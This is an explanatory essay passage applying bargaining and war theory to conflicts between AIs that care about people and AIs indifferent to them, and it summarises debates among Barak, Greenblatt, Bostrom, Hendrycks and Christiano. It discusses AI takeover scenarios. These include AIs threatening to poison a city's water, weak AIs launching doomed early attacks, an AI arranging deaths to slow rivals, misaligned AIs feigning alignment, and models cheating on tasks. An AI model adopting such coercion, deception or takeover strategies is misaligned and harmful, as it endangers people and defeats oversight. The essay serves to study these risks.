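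Suppose two AIs are in dispute over something worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI itself knows which. A strong AI beats a weak one with probability 0.8 and another strong one with probability 0.5, so it expects to win with probability 0.65. If each side loses 10 by fighting, war is worth 55 to a strong AI, so two strong AIs would both reject an equal split. If each side loses 15 or more, war is worth at most 50, so every AI can accept the split.

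In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances more than human enemies usually do. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, people understand little about how AIs make decisions, and humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same data. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they will not believe an AI can be a real opponent.

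The lack of earlier wars would be as much of a problem between two AIs. They might understand each other better than people understand them, especially if they had similar designs, but mixed deployment is supposed to benefit from different designs. Two of Goldstein's suggestions conflict on this point. He would like AIs to analyse information as humans do, so that both sides estimate their chances similarly, but he also suggests building AIs that think very differently from one another, so that they find it hard to unite against people. Differences that make an alliance harder could also make two AIs more likely to misjudge each other and fight.

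### Promises that a stronger AI would break

War can also start when both AIs agree on the odds but expect them to change. Suppose the caring AI is improving faster, so its chance of winning will rise from 0.6 now to 0.9 later.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Caring AI's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| What war is worth to the caring AI | 50 | 80 |
| What war is worth to the indifferent AI | 30 | 0 |
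| Most the indifferent AI could get in a deal | 50 | 20 |

The caring AI would get 80 by fighting later, so it would then reject any deal that gave the indifferent AI more than 20. The indifferent AI can get 30 on average by fighting now, so it attacks early.

Both would have done better if the caring AI could have promised the indifferent one 35 units permanently and kept 65. But once the caring AI is stronger, it can demand more, and no court or police force will stop it. Its concern for people doesn't make the promise more reliable, because it could use the extra units to help people. The indifferent AI would need evidence that the caring AI also keeps its word to AIs it doesn't care about.

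Fearon calls this a preventive war. He points out that the weaker side attacks because it expects peace on bad terms, even if it doesn't fear that its rival will attack it later. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way, but he thinks the motive usually contributes to a war without being enough to cause it.

The caring AI could try to prevent the war by limiting its own growth. If the caring AI's chance of winning never rose above 0.8, the indifferent AI could still hope for up to 30 units later and would have less reason to attack. The caring AI could also give the indifferent AI some income in advance, but it may not have enough to offer. Suppose the hardware produces a yearly income, each year's income is worth 90% as much as the previous year's, and the whole stream is worth 100 units. The first year's income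 is then worth 10. Even if the caring AI gave up all of it and accepted the smallest share it would tolerate from then on, the indifferent AI would get 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 units, less than the 30 it expects from war.

Giving a rival hardware as a concession causes another problem, because hardware is also a source of power. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. An AI that hands over a data centre may likewise make its rival's next demand harder to refuse. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any agreement about whether AIs may improve themselves or must accept an off-switch, since the agreement would change who is stronger.

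Goldstein expects AIs to gain power quickly compared with humans because developers will give them more data and computing power, new abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve AIs. If both AIs improve at the same rate, however, the caring AI's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and neither has this reason to attack. The danger comes from one pulling ahead, particularly in a sudden jump. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational sides can often bargain through a gradual shift in power. This gives people who hope for a peaceful mix another reason to want slow and even AI progress.

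If the caring AI were the weaker side in this example, it would be less willing to attack, because a war might kill people. If it counted the expected deaths as a loss of 15 units, fighting now would be worth 15 units to it instead of 30, so it would attack early only if it expected less than 15 from a later deal. But the indifferent AI could exploit this reluctance by offering as little as 15 units now, instead of the 30 or more it would otherwise have to offer.

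### Striking first

A pre-emptive war, by contrast, starts because whoever attacks first has an advantage. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

Suppose the caring AI has a 0.7 probability of winning the 100 units if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if the indifferent AI does. If fighting loses each side 10 units, the caring AI expects 60 units from striking first and the indifferent AI expects 45. Each must get at least that much from peace to prefer it, which would take 105 units when there are only 100. In general, no peaceful split is stable if striking first changes the probability of winning by more than the combined losses from fighting,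 as a share of the prize.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been enough to start a war between states. European leaders greatly overestimated this advantage in July 1914, but they had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems more dangerous. AIs might be more like the gunslingers than states are if one could disable another's computers before it responded, but an AI with copies in many places would be much harder to disable in one attack.

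### Fighting without limits

If a war begins, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies find limits by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a coastline, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These stopping places, called focal points, can work without negotiation.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A well-known limit on fighting could give both sides that confidence, but Goldstein expects many of the usual limits to be missing between humans and AIs. For example, human armies spare enemy civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but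 AIs may have no civilians.

Two AIs would have more in common, since both would depend on data centres, electricity and stored copies of themselves. They could agree not to attack backups, or retaliate for the loss of a data centre by destroying one of the other's. But there would be no such balance over people, because the caring AI would want both sides to spare cities and the indifferent AI would have nothing similar to protect. Goldstein also notes that data centres may be inside cities, in which case a caring AI might be unable to attack its rival's hardware without killing the people it wants to save.

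### Threats against the people an AI cares about

An AI that is indifferent to people may find them useful as hostages against an AI that cares about them. Suppose the two AIs have agreed on a split and the caring AI has 60 units. The indifferent AI demands 30 of them and threatens to poison a city's water if it doesn't get them. The caring AI would consider the deaths as bad as losing 40 units, so if it believes the threat, it does better to give up the 30.

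The same threat against the indifferent AI would achieve nothing, because it doesn't value the people in the city. Someone could still threaten its hardware or its project. But the worst that can usually happen to a project is that it's destroyed, whereas people can be made to suffer so much that a caring AI would consider it worse than if they had never existed. A participant in an online discussion also noted that humans are easier to kill than AIs, which makes threats against them more believable.

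A caring AI could make some people less safe than if no AI cared about them. An indifferent AI has no reason to take hostages unless someone powerful would make concessions to free them. It might still kill people who were in its way, but it wouldn't look for ways to hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks threats against altruistic values might be the largest source of expected suffering from advanced AI. But human governments also care about people, so indifferent AIs could have a use for hostages even if no caring AI existed.

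### Refusing to pay

The indifferent AI may have no reason to carry out its threat against the city. Suppose poisoning the water would leave it 5 units worse off. Once the caring AI has refused its demand, the indifferent AI would lose those 5 units and gain nothing by following through. A rational threatener would then back down, and a target that knew this would refuse.

The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda describes several reasons such a threat might be believable. An AI that meets many others may carry out threats to build a reputation. It may also make itself unable to back down, for example by creating another AI that will carry out the threat automatically. Or it may be inclined to carry out threats even when doing so leaves it worse off. In experiments, people often turn down an unfair share of a sum of money even though refusing leaves them with nothing, and AIs that learn from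 people or from competing with one another might acquire similar habits.

If the indifferent AI can bind itself in this way, it gains 30 when the caring AI gives in and loses 5 when it doesn't. If the caring AI gives in with probability y, the threat is worth 30y − 5(1 − y) on average, which is positive when y is above one in seven. The caring AI can therefore discourage threats by becoming known for never giving in. States have fought for similar reasons. Fearon suggests that a small country such as Finland may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show others that it is hard to conquer.

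A policy of refusal protects people only if the threatener learns about it and believes it before committing to the threat. A threatener that expected a different policy may already have made its threat automatic. The caring AI loses 30 each time it gives in, and 40 each time it refuses and the threatener goes ahead. It therefore loses less on average by refusing if fewer than three-quarters of threateners go ahead, even before counting the threats that refusing prevents. But when a threatener goes ahead, the people in the city die because of a policy meant to protect people elsewhere. A caring AI may find that policy hard to keep, and a threatener that knows this has more reason to test it.

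Retaliation might deter such threats. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list that matches each city with something the attacker would lose for destroying it. Goldstein would match human cities with computing clusters. If the caring AI could reliably destroy 35 units of the indifferent AI's hardware in return for the city, the indifferent AI would lose 40 units by carrying out the threat, instead of 5. The threat would then be worthwhile only if the chance of payment were above four in seven. The caring AI would also have to convince its rival that it would retaliate, even though retaliation would come too late to save anyone in the city.

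AIs with different values can both make commitments they can't take back. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each order a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each gives the order before it can check what the other has done, they will be locked into incompatible demands.

This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units. If only one locks in a demand for the whole prize, it gets all 100. If both do, each loses 100, and if neither does, each gets 50. When neither can predict the other, the equilibrium is for each to lock in its demand with probability one-third. Both then do so one time in nine, and each gets about 33 units on average. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda suggests that an AI could instead bind itself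 to fight only if the other refuses a particular split. Both should prefer this if the split gives each more than 33 units. But it can still fail if the AIs disagree about what split is fair or estimate the payoffs differently.

### Making threats target something harmless

In 2017 and 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed a way to protect people even if some threats are carried out. An AI could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it doesn't really value but treats as important when threatened. Threateners would then target the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

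For example, before it receives any threats, the caring AI could change itself so that it treats the destruction of a particular pile of granite cubes as a loss of 40 units. The indifferent AI would lose 4 units by smashing the cubes and 5 by poisoning the city. If it believes that the caring AI is equally likely to give in to either threat, it will threaten the cubes. The caring AI still loses 30 units whenever it gives in, but when it refuses, only the cubes are destroyed. If it refuses one time in five, each threat made against the cubes instead of the city avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8 units in human lives.

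The indifferent AI has no reason to object, because threatening the cubes gives it the same chance of being paid at a slightly lower cost. The lower cost also makes threats a little more attractive, since threatening the cubes is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above about 12%, compared with 14% for the city. The designer has to choose a surrogate just cheap enough to threaten that it attracts the existing threats without encouraging many new ones.

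The method depends on the caring AI treating the cubes as seriously as it treats people. If it gives in to threats less often because the cubes are only granite, the indifferent AI will go back to threatening the city. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda also points out that AIs are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so the caring AI would have to prove that its surrogate goal was real. Its behaviour might show this, but protecting the cubes convincingly could take resources away from protecting people. Cryptography might let it prove what the goal was without revealing exactly how it would respond to a threat.

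The AI might also want to protect the surrogate. It could adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each one would have to be a more attractive target than the last, so the AI could end up giving away far more than if it had stopped at the first. Nobody has yet worked out how to train an AI to choose a good surrogate and stop there.

Surrogate goals also protect only against AIs that make threats to get something from the caring AI. An indifferent AI that drains a town's water for cooling isn't making a threat, so a surrogate goal gives it no reason to spare the town.

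### Replacing a war with a simulation

Surrogate goals are an example of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) call safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. According to DiGiovanni, the main advantage of these changes is that the AIs don't have to agree on a fair division. They can make the same demands as before but lose less if they fail to agree.

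Another example is a simulated war. Suppose both AIs trust a simulator that gives the caring AI a 60% chance of winning, and they agree that the simulated winner will get all 100 units. On average, the caring AI gets 60 units and the indifferent AI gets 40, whereas a real war would be worth only 50 to the caring AI and 30 to the indifferent one. Nobody dies, and the method works even if the prize can't be divided.

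The loser might still reject the result and attack, or the winner might later lose the prize to a rival that has grown stronger. Powell (2006) argues that wars over things that can't be divided are really caused by this lack of trust, since two sides that trusted each other could draw lots instead of fighting. So a simulator doesn't solve the earlier problem of the caring AI whose chance of winning rises to 0.9, unless something also stops that AI from taking back what it loses.

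DiGiovanni describes other reasons an AI might refuse such a scheme. If war becomes less harmful, the other side may demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks. An AI might demand 50% if it knew that failed negotiations would mean a real war, but 60% if it expected a simulated one. Its rival would then want proof that the scheme hadn't raised the AI's demands. Two AIs might also disagree about which scheme to use. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each AI would choose to take part, but these include assumptions about what the AIs believe and how precisely they can check each other's behaviour.

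### Early attacks as warnings

Some people think conflict among AIs could help humanity. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who doubts that early AIs will be able to take over the world quickly, argues that a hostile AI can't wait indefinitely to act. If it waits, it may become better able to defeat humanity, but developers will also build more rivals, including later versions of the same AI that may have slightly different goals and will probably have fewer faults.

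The writer estimates an AI's chance of final victory by dividing its chance of defeating humanity by the effective number of AIs competing. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity now and is the only one competing. If its chance doubles every year and the number of competitors grows by half, it does best to wait between six and seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. Its chance of final victory is then about 7%. But if its chance grows by half every year and the number of competitors doubles, waiting four years cuts its chance of final victory from 1% to about 0.3%, so it does best to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail.

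On this view, weak AIs would make a series of doomed attacks, which would alert people to the danger while they could still respond. Rival AIs might also report one another to gain people's trust, or join with humans against whichever AI was closest to winning. Like the weak AIs, the indifferent AI in the preventive war example attacks because it expects to be worse off later.

The warnings could involve many deaths. The writer suggests that an AI might arrange for a rival to kill hundreds or thousands of people so that frightened governments would slow the development of new AIs. The argument also depends on the assumptions that hostile AIs want everything for themselves and that early attacks are easy to recognise. But an AI that quietly sabotages a competitor may give people no warning. The writer accepts that the argument hardly matters if the first powerful AI can take over within months.

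The strategy also relies on AIs struggling to cooperate. In one example, two AIs that both wait get 50 units each. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and its victim gets 10, and if both attack, they get 20 each. Each AI does better by attacking, whether the other attacks or waits, but it gains only 1 unit by attacking an AI that waits. If attacking first were worth 49 instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other would both wait and keep preparing to defeat humanity.

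### Whether capable AIs would settle

One reader of that argument objected that AIs with different goals could merge them, as Dai had suggested, instead of fighting. Others thought that AIs able to inspect each other's beliefs could avoid many of the misunderstandings and broken promises that cause human wars. Another reader was unconvinced, arguing that human superpowers can't guarantee world peace by signing a contract and that each AI would keep looking for ways to take the other's share.

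Binding agreements would solve most of the problems in Fearon's theory. If the caring AI could bind its future versions to leave the indifferent AI 35 units, the change in the odds from 0.6 to 0.9 would no longer be a reason for war. But inspecting an AI's code may not be enough to prove that it is bound. One participant in another discussion asked how the AI's partner would know that it had no hidden backup ready to break the agreement later.

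DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but thinks this is far from certain. One danger is that earlier AIs, or the people supervising them, might make crude threats or promises that later systems can't undo. Another is that if developers sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war leaves no humans to ask, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone, though this would also give a misaligned AI an excuse to change its values.

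A settlement between capable AIs would not necessarily be good for people either. In the example of the poisoned city, the caring AI could keep the peace by giving up 30 of its 60 units, leaving it half as much to use for human welfare. If it expected to give in whenever someone threatened people, its rivals could anticipate this and offer it a smaller share from the start. How much a caring AI can keep for people therefore depends on how well it can protect them and how skilfully it bargains.

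## Whether AIs that protect humans could outmatch those that endanger them

A caring AI that can easily defeat its rivals is much less vulnerable to their threats. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AIs on humanity's side could have that advantage. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not its absolute power.

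Barak's example is North Korea, which by the estimates he gives has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably biological and chemical weapons too. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is now a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak accepts that humanity would be doomed if the only superintelligence wanted to destroy it. But if many actors have superintelligences, he thinks the outcome depends on the balance between the aligned and unaligned ones.

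Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or neutral purposes such as making a profit. At present, the world spends far more on policing, defence and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on doing harm. AI will increase what each side can do with its resources. If defence stays far enough ahead, Barak expects the present order to continue. He accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would change the ratio of defensive to offensive resources needed, but he doesn't think that ratio could be infinite.

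Suppose attackers have 1% of the world's computing power, defenders have 5% and neutral users have 94%. The defenders are ahead by 5 to 1. In a long emergency, governments could raise that ratio to 99 to 1 by redirecting the neutral users' computers to defence, but it would stay at 5 to 1 in an attack that was over within an hour.

The defending AIs in Barak's argument mainly follow rules, like LeCun's AI police, and need not care about humans. He wants an AI to obey a specification written by humans, to read it as a reasonable person would, and to use moral principles only where the specification is unclear. He grants that somebody could write a specification that requires an AI to do as much harm as possible, and he relies on the other AIs to contain that AI. When readers questioned this in the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he said that he does want models to care about humans,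 but also to defer to them. His argument about relative power applies whether the defending AIs care about humans or mainly follow rules.

### The cost of very large attacks

Barak also expects the effort an attack requires to rise faster than the damage it does. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, he says, is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. He guesses that destroying 99% of the population would take ten times as much effort as destroying 90%, or more. A graph of damage against effort would then be S-shaped, with damage levelling off before the whole population was destroyed.

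Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted this in the same discussion. The reason terrorists rarely kill thousands at once may be that extra deaths do little for their cause, not that large attacks are so difficult. He thought killing 99% of people would take about twice the effort of killing 90%, and that few would take comfort in defeating an AI after it had killed 90% of humanity.

An attack can also change the balance of power that Barak relies on. Greenblatt imagined an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources that destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. It would then have about twice as much as all the survivors combined, and could outgrow them. An AI that started with 10% would have about as much as everyone else combined after destroying 89% of what they had. So even if killing the last few people is extremely hard, an attacker may not have to do it to win.

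Barak doubts that intelligence is what attackers mostly lack. He thinks better intelligence would have helped the defenders more than the attackers at Pearl Harbor, on 11 September 2001 and on 7 October 2023. He adds that the attackers might have held off if they had foreseen the consequences, since such attacks usually fail to advance the attackers' aims. But this is reassuring only if attacking is a mistake, and an indifferent AI that correctly calculated that it would win would have no such reason to hold back.

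The North Korean example has a similar limit. Other countries have not disarmed North Korea, and they could not be sure of stopping every missile. Containment works largely because North Korea's leaders want to survive and expect retaliation. In the earlier example of the coffee-fetching robot, this corresponds to a large value of c, the expected loss from retaliation. An AI with hidden copies of itself might have less to lose, and one that released a disease might hope that nobody would trace the disease back to it.

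### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If some future weapon is cheap to make and impossible to defend against, outnumbering the attackers may not be enough. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

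Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Other physicists would have had the same idea even if Szilard had kept quiet, and people would have hidden some glass and batteries if governments had banned them. A few people who wanted to destroy cities, or were merely curious, could have ruined many of them.

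The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

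Barak rejects the hypothesis. He argues that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first, such as a cheaper way to enrich uranium, giving people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which showed during COVID-19 that they could quickly impose harsh restrictions.

The first reply works only for technologies that have a defence. In Bostrom's story, Szilard discovers the easy bomb first, but this helps him little. On the pandemic, one reader objected that the restrictions worked only because the disease was not deadlier. The reader added that they cost far more than creating such a pandemic would have, and used up political goodwill that governments may need next time. Governments also imposed the restrictions after the disease had begun to spread, whereas an easy bomb has to be stopped before it explodes.

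Barak and Bostrom may disagree less than they appear to. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a world that stays semi-anarchic, and a world where aligned AIs can find and stop every would-be attacker is arguably no longer semi-anarchic. Barak could therefore accept the hypothesis and predict that AI will provide the policing Bostrom says is missing. But he would probably dislike the amount of surveillance this requires. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he lists concentration of power among the main ways AI could turn out badly, and writes that a future controlled by AIs or a few unelected people would not be good even if everyone were well off.

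### Defending fifty targets

The lead that defenders need depends on what they have to protect. Suppose an attacker can put one unit of effort into attacking any one of 50 cities' water systems, and a system is safe only if the defender has put at least as much effort into protecting it. If the defender doesn't know which city the attacker will choose, it needs one unit for each city, or 50 in all.

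| Situation | Defence needed per unit of attack | Defender's share of the combined resources |
|---|---|---|
| Defence costs five times as much as attack | 250 | 99.6% |
| Defence costs the same as attack | 50 | 98% |
| Defence costs a fifth as much | 10 | 91% |
| Defence costs the same, but a warning narrows the targets to five | 5 | 83% |
| Defence costs a fifth as much and a warning narrows the targets to five | 1 | 50% |

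The amount of defence needed is the number of places the attacker might strike multiplied by the resources needed to defend a place relative to those needed to attack it. Defenders with a lead of 5 to 1 would be safe only if they had good warning, while those with a lead of 99 to 1 would be safe in every case except the first. Defenders who could reach any city in time would need far less, because one mobile unit could protect all 50 cities.

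A defender with too few units to guard every city can place them at random. With 25 units for the 50 cities, it would stop half of all attacks if the attacker couldn't see which cities were guarded, and none if the attacker could. In his 2026 essay, Barak points out that a much more intelligent player may be able to predict an opponent's strategy but not its random choices. Placing units at random would therefore keep some of its value against a cleverer AI.

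Even a small gap matters if the attacker can keep trying. With 49 of the 50 cities under guard, each attack has a 2% chance of succeeding, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent attacks succeeds. The defender has to make failed attempts risky for the attacker, for example by finding them after the first one. Partly for this reason, Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention. Refusing dangerous requests works only if the AI does it every time, but detection can work by catching the attacker once. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, the attacker has only a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed.

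Michael Thiessen, a LessWrong user, thinks the imbalance between attack and defence is a more persuasive objection to competing AIs than Yudkowsky's claim that they would cooperate against people. An AI guarding his home couldn't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. It would have to monitor and control far more than the home, possibly the whole world. In the example of the cities, the defender must therefore also count everything its defences rely on as a target. Homeowners manage without such control today because most burglars fear arrest, so Thiessen's point is strongest when the attacker has nothing to fear.

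### Software

Defending software may take far fewer resources than defending cities, because one correction to a program works for every copy. But every user has to install the correction, and an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against every uncorrected copy.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, which attracted far more attention in 2026 after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He says software is insecure now partly because developers earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and the harm from a break-in often falls on other people. He adds that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff, and that people fall for fake messages and misspelt web addresses.

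AI could help with all of these. If writing code becomes almost free, developers will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI may eventually be able to prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs meet their specifications. Even a small charity could use AI agents to install updates and monitor its network day and night.

Barak expects more trouble in the short run, because attackers may start using AI sooner than defenders. He wants AI companies and governments to speed up defenders more than attackers, and says some efforts to do this have begun. One way is to give defenders the strongest models early. The benefit of a head start depends on how quickly people act on what the models find. Suppose defenders get a new model 60 days before attackers do, and it immediately finds a flaw and a fix. If organisations take 30 days on average to install the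 fix, with the same chance of doing so each day, about 14% will still be exposed when attackers get the model. If they take 180 days on average, 72% will be.

The same head start might therefore protect most large technology companies but few hospitals. Counting the flaws that defenders find early would exaggerate the benefit. A better test would compare a head start with giving both sides a model at once, measuring how many systems are still exposed when attackers catch up and how many break-ins follow. Barak gives no such figures. He bases his forecast that defence will win on how software companies and their customers behave, and the model above shows that even a good long-run forecast could miss serious damage in the first few months.

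Attackers can also trick AI defenders by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads, or by persuading it to ignore its rules. Barak thinks that AIs and humans make different mistakes, so the two together could be more secure than either alone. He also suggests that protecting many different systems might partly be a matter of protecting and updating one layer of AI that they all share. That would take less work than protecting each system separately, but it would bring back the risk of correlated failure, because a flaw in the shared layer would expose every system at once.

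### Biology

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the weapon without anyone noticing, which helps explain why such attacks are rare. But he thinks lack of information is a bigger obstacle to biological attacks than to chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and AI can supply it. Because freely available models keep improving, he expects that companies will not always be able to block such advice. He therefore sees refusals as a way to gain time to develop better defences, such as early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these would also help against natural pandemics.

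In the 2025 discussion, Greenblatt tested Barak's argument with mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Greenblatt thought that 50 experts with ten years and a lot of money could in principle make them, and that this would probably kill most people. Another participant thought the project was too difficult and that people would eventually find a countermeasure. Greenblatt replied that antibiotics might keep people alive for a while but would not stop most large plants from dying.

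Barak, who said he was no expert in biology, answered that if 50 experts were trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it, the 5,000 would have a good chance. Greenblatt thought the ratio needed might be well over this 100 to 1 during some period of technological development. If the 5,000 had to divide themselves equally among 50 possible kinds of attack, each group would have 100 people facing up to 50 attackers. Against all 50, a group would succeed only if defence took no more than twice as much effort as attack.

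Both men were guessing at the ratio, and they agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Greenblatt thought intelligence agencies could perhaps stop this particular project fairly easily if they tried. He also thought that people could possibly win a war against a rogue AI, even one much more capable than humans, and that defence might not be at much of a disadvantage once technology reached its limits. But he warned that defence might then require extreme measures, such as everyone living inside a high-security laboratory. For biology, at least, stopping attackers before they have a weapon seems much better than relying on surviving it.

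### Many dangerous inventions in a short time

Another participant objected more broadly that superintelligent AIs might produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many new ways to kill people. The aligned AIs would have to find a defence against each in time. At that speed, a defence that would normally take ten years to build would have to be ready in six months, but factories and vaccine trials may not speed up as much as research.

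Suppose the aligned AIs have a 95% chance of dealing with each dangerous technology. If their successes are independent, they have about a 60% chance of dealing with all of ten technologies and about a 36% chance of dealing with all of twenty.

Barak thought this objection treated the advantage of attack as infinite. The participant disagreed and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, which would have taken a finite effort to deflect, but far more than anyone could have managed then. Barak answered that people could keep unaligned AIs at bay if aligned ones dominated them completely, though he was not promising safety. He meant dominance like that of the United States over North Korea, rather than its position relative to Russia in nuclear weapons.

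The calculation assumes that the defenders wait for each technology and then look for a defense against it. If they can instead find the unaligned AIs and take away their computers, one success removes all twenty dangers. Barak's argument is therefore much stronger if the defenders use their lead to disarm attackers than if they use it to defend against each technology. However, they would also need to know who is dangerous in order to disarm them all.

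### Whose side each AI is on

The ratio of defence to attack is hard to measure if some AIs only pretend to be on the defenders' side. Suppose aligned AIs seem to have 99% of all computing power, but misaligned AIs secretly control a tenth of that share. The real ratio is then about 8 to 1 (89.1 to 10.9), not 99 to 1. With 50 cities to protect, being wrong about which side a tenth of the defenders are on matters more than almost any plausible change in the total number of computers.

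One participant agreed with Barak that the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably false, and that things would probably go well if many groups had superintelligences and most of these were aligned. But the participant expected a few projects to hold most of the power. Like Alexander, the participant also thought careful developers would be slower, so the most powerful AIs at any time would tend to be misaligned. Barak replied that alignment makes AIs more useful, which gives companies a reason to pay for it. The participant answered that an AI only pretending to be aligned would seem just as useful until it was too late.

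In July 2026, Barak argued that current models show what he calls bounded misalignment. They may cheat at a task or break a sensible rule to finish it, but they do not generally pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. If that is right, people can use one AI to monitor another without much fear of collusion, even when the monitor is the stronger of the two. Barak could not rule out that more capable models would begin to scheme.

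Barak also considers what happens when AIs help to build their successors. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink from one version to the next. If each generation had 10% less of it than the one before, about a third would remain after ten generations, whereas a 10% increase each time would result in 2.6 times as much. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough, but says this remains to be seen.

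### Competition and selfish AIs

Even if the defenders start with a large lead, competition may reduce it. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will apply to AIs, because it occurs whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others, with or without genes. Companies already copy successful designs and drop unsuccessful ones, and a generation of AIs could be far shorter than a human generation.

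Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Other companies will then copy it or lose business. AIs that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

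The size of the effect depends on what share of their earnings the caring AIs spend on people. Suppose caring AIs start with 99 units of resources and indifferent AIs with one. The indifferent AIs reinvest everything they earn and grow by 25% a year. The caring AIs spend a fifth of their earnings on protecting and helping people, so they grow by 20%. After 17 years, the caring AIs' lead has fallen below 50 to 1, which is too small to protect all 50 cities. The two sides become equal after about 113 years. If these were monthly growth rates, the lead would fall below 50 to 1 in 17 months, and the sides would be equal in less than ten years.

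The caring AIs could stop this by using their power. If they took or destroyed 4% of the indifferent AIs' resources each year, both sides would grow by 20% and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. Human societies similarly fine companies that break the law, to make breaking it unprofitable. Hendrycks's conclusion is most convincing if nobody restrains the indifferent AIs, and he proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, limits on what AIs may do and more careful design of their motives.

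### Copying the rivals' strategies

Christiano suggests another way for caring AIs to keep up, called strategy-stealing. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that the second player in some games has no winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain about as much. The humans would want flexible influence, meaning resources such as money, computers and knowledge that are useful for almost any goal.

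If people and their aligned AIs have 99% of the world's resources, they can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group copies the unaligned AI's strategy, together they should end up with 99% of the resources on average. They might do better by cooperating to shut it down. In the growth example, the caring AIs would reinvest everything, grow by 25% a year like their rivals, and use what they had saved to help people later.

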